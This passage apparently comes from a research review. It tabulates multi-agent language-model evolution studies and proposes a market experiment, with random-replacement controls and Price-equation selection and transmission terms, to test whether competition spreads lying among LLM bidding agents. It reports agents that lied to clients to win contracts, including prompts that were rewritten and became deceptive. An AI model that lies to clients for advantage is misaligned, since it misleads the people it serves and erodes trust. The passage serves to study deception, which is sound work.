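| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | Three instructions | Nothing; the researchers calculated future shares | Payoff against each type | Projection from 10 runs per pairing | Payoff-maximisers won the coin game; two stable outcomes in the dilemma |
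| Willis and colleagues | Model and attitude | Model and attitude, with rare random changes | Payoff compared with a peer's | 2,000 generations, 100 runs per game and group size | Selfish attitude won in large groups |
| Ying and colleagues | Model and guidance | Nothing; each agent rewrote its own instructions | The client's choice | One rewrite, 3 runs | More wins, lying common throughout |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Prompts | Reworded prompts | Avoiding bankruptcy, then profit | 25 rounds, 10 runs per rule | Accuracy rose or collapsed, depending on the rule |

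None of these experiments tests whether competition spreads deception that nobody asked for. Pilgrim and colleagues come closest in method, but they studied accuracy. Ying and colleagues studied deception but not selection. Someone could combine the two by running the bidding contests as a market with copying.

Each population might start with 20 agents whose prompts differ in how often they lead to lies. Before the market opens, the researchers would have a language model reword several of the prompts and check that the new versions lead to lies about as often as the originals. If they don't, the trait isn't heritable and selection can't spread it. An honest bidder should be able to win many of the contracts, unlike in the online shop. The agents shouldn't know that anyone will copy them, since knowing this could change their behaviour.

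In every round, a program would remove the two agents with the fewest contracts and replace them with reworded copies of the most successful, so 200 rounds would replace the population 20 times over. It would be useful to run two markets, one in which clients never discover a lie and one in which they discover a fifth of the lies and refuse to pay. Comparing them would show how much checking it takes to change the result.

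The experiment needs separate populations because a single one may become deceptive by chance. If lying were equally likely to rise or fall in each population, ten independent populations would all move in the same direction only once in 512 experiments, on average. The populations mustn't exchange prompts or messages, since agents that communicate can become alike without selection, as Ashery and colleagues' agents did. The experiment should also use several language models, because Claude and GPT-4o behaved very differently in the giving game.

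Each population needs its own control. The control would replace the same number of agents in the same rounds and give the parents the same numbers of offspring, but it would choose at random which agents to replace and which become parents. This is stricter than the control that Pilgrim and colleagues used, in which replacement was faster than in their accuracy market. With two markets, ten populations in each and a control for every population, the agents would submit 160,000 bids, about eleven times the number of answers that Pilgrim and colleagues collected.

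#### Measuring both Price terms

The researchers would also measure how often each prompt lies in contests separate from those that decided which prompts to copy. Otherwise, a prompt that happened to lie often in the contests it won would look more deceptive than it is, and its offspring would wrongly seem more honest by comparison.

For example, agents might lie in 10 per cent of bids on average before a round of removal and copying, and in 14 per cent after it. The researchers then work out what the average would have been if every new agent had lied exactly as often as its parent. If that figure is 13 per cent, the selection term is 3 percentage points and the transmission term is 1. In the controls, the selection term should average about zero over many populations, and the transmission term would show whether rewording alone makes prompts more deceptive.

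Pilgrim and colleagues have published their prompts, transcripts and data, including which agent descended from which. Anyone could therefore calculate both terms for the agents' accuracy without running a new experiment, although many of the agents answered too few questions for a precise estimate.

A positive selection term in most market populations, but not in the controls, would be strong evidence that selection spreads lying. If lying rose equally in markets and controls, the cause would be the model that rewords the prompts, and replacing that model should change the result. If the term were positive only where clients never discover lies, the result would support the claim for unchecked markets and count against it elsewhere. If the term were close to zero or negative in both markets, the claim would have failed under conditions fairly favourable to it.

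Even a positive selection term wouldn't prove that lying helps agents win contracts, because lying could spread merely because it tends to occur with a confident style that clients like. Accuracy similarly fell in the token market although wrong answers earned nothing extra. The researchers could test this by taking the winning prompts, adding an instruction that effectively prevents false claims, and entering both versions in the same market. If the honest versions won just as many contracts, lying would have spread because of another trait, and developers could remove the lying without losing sales.
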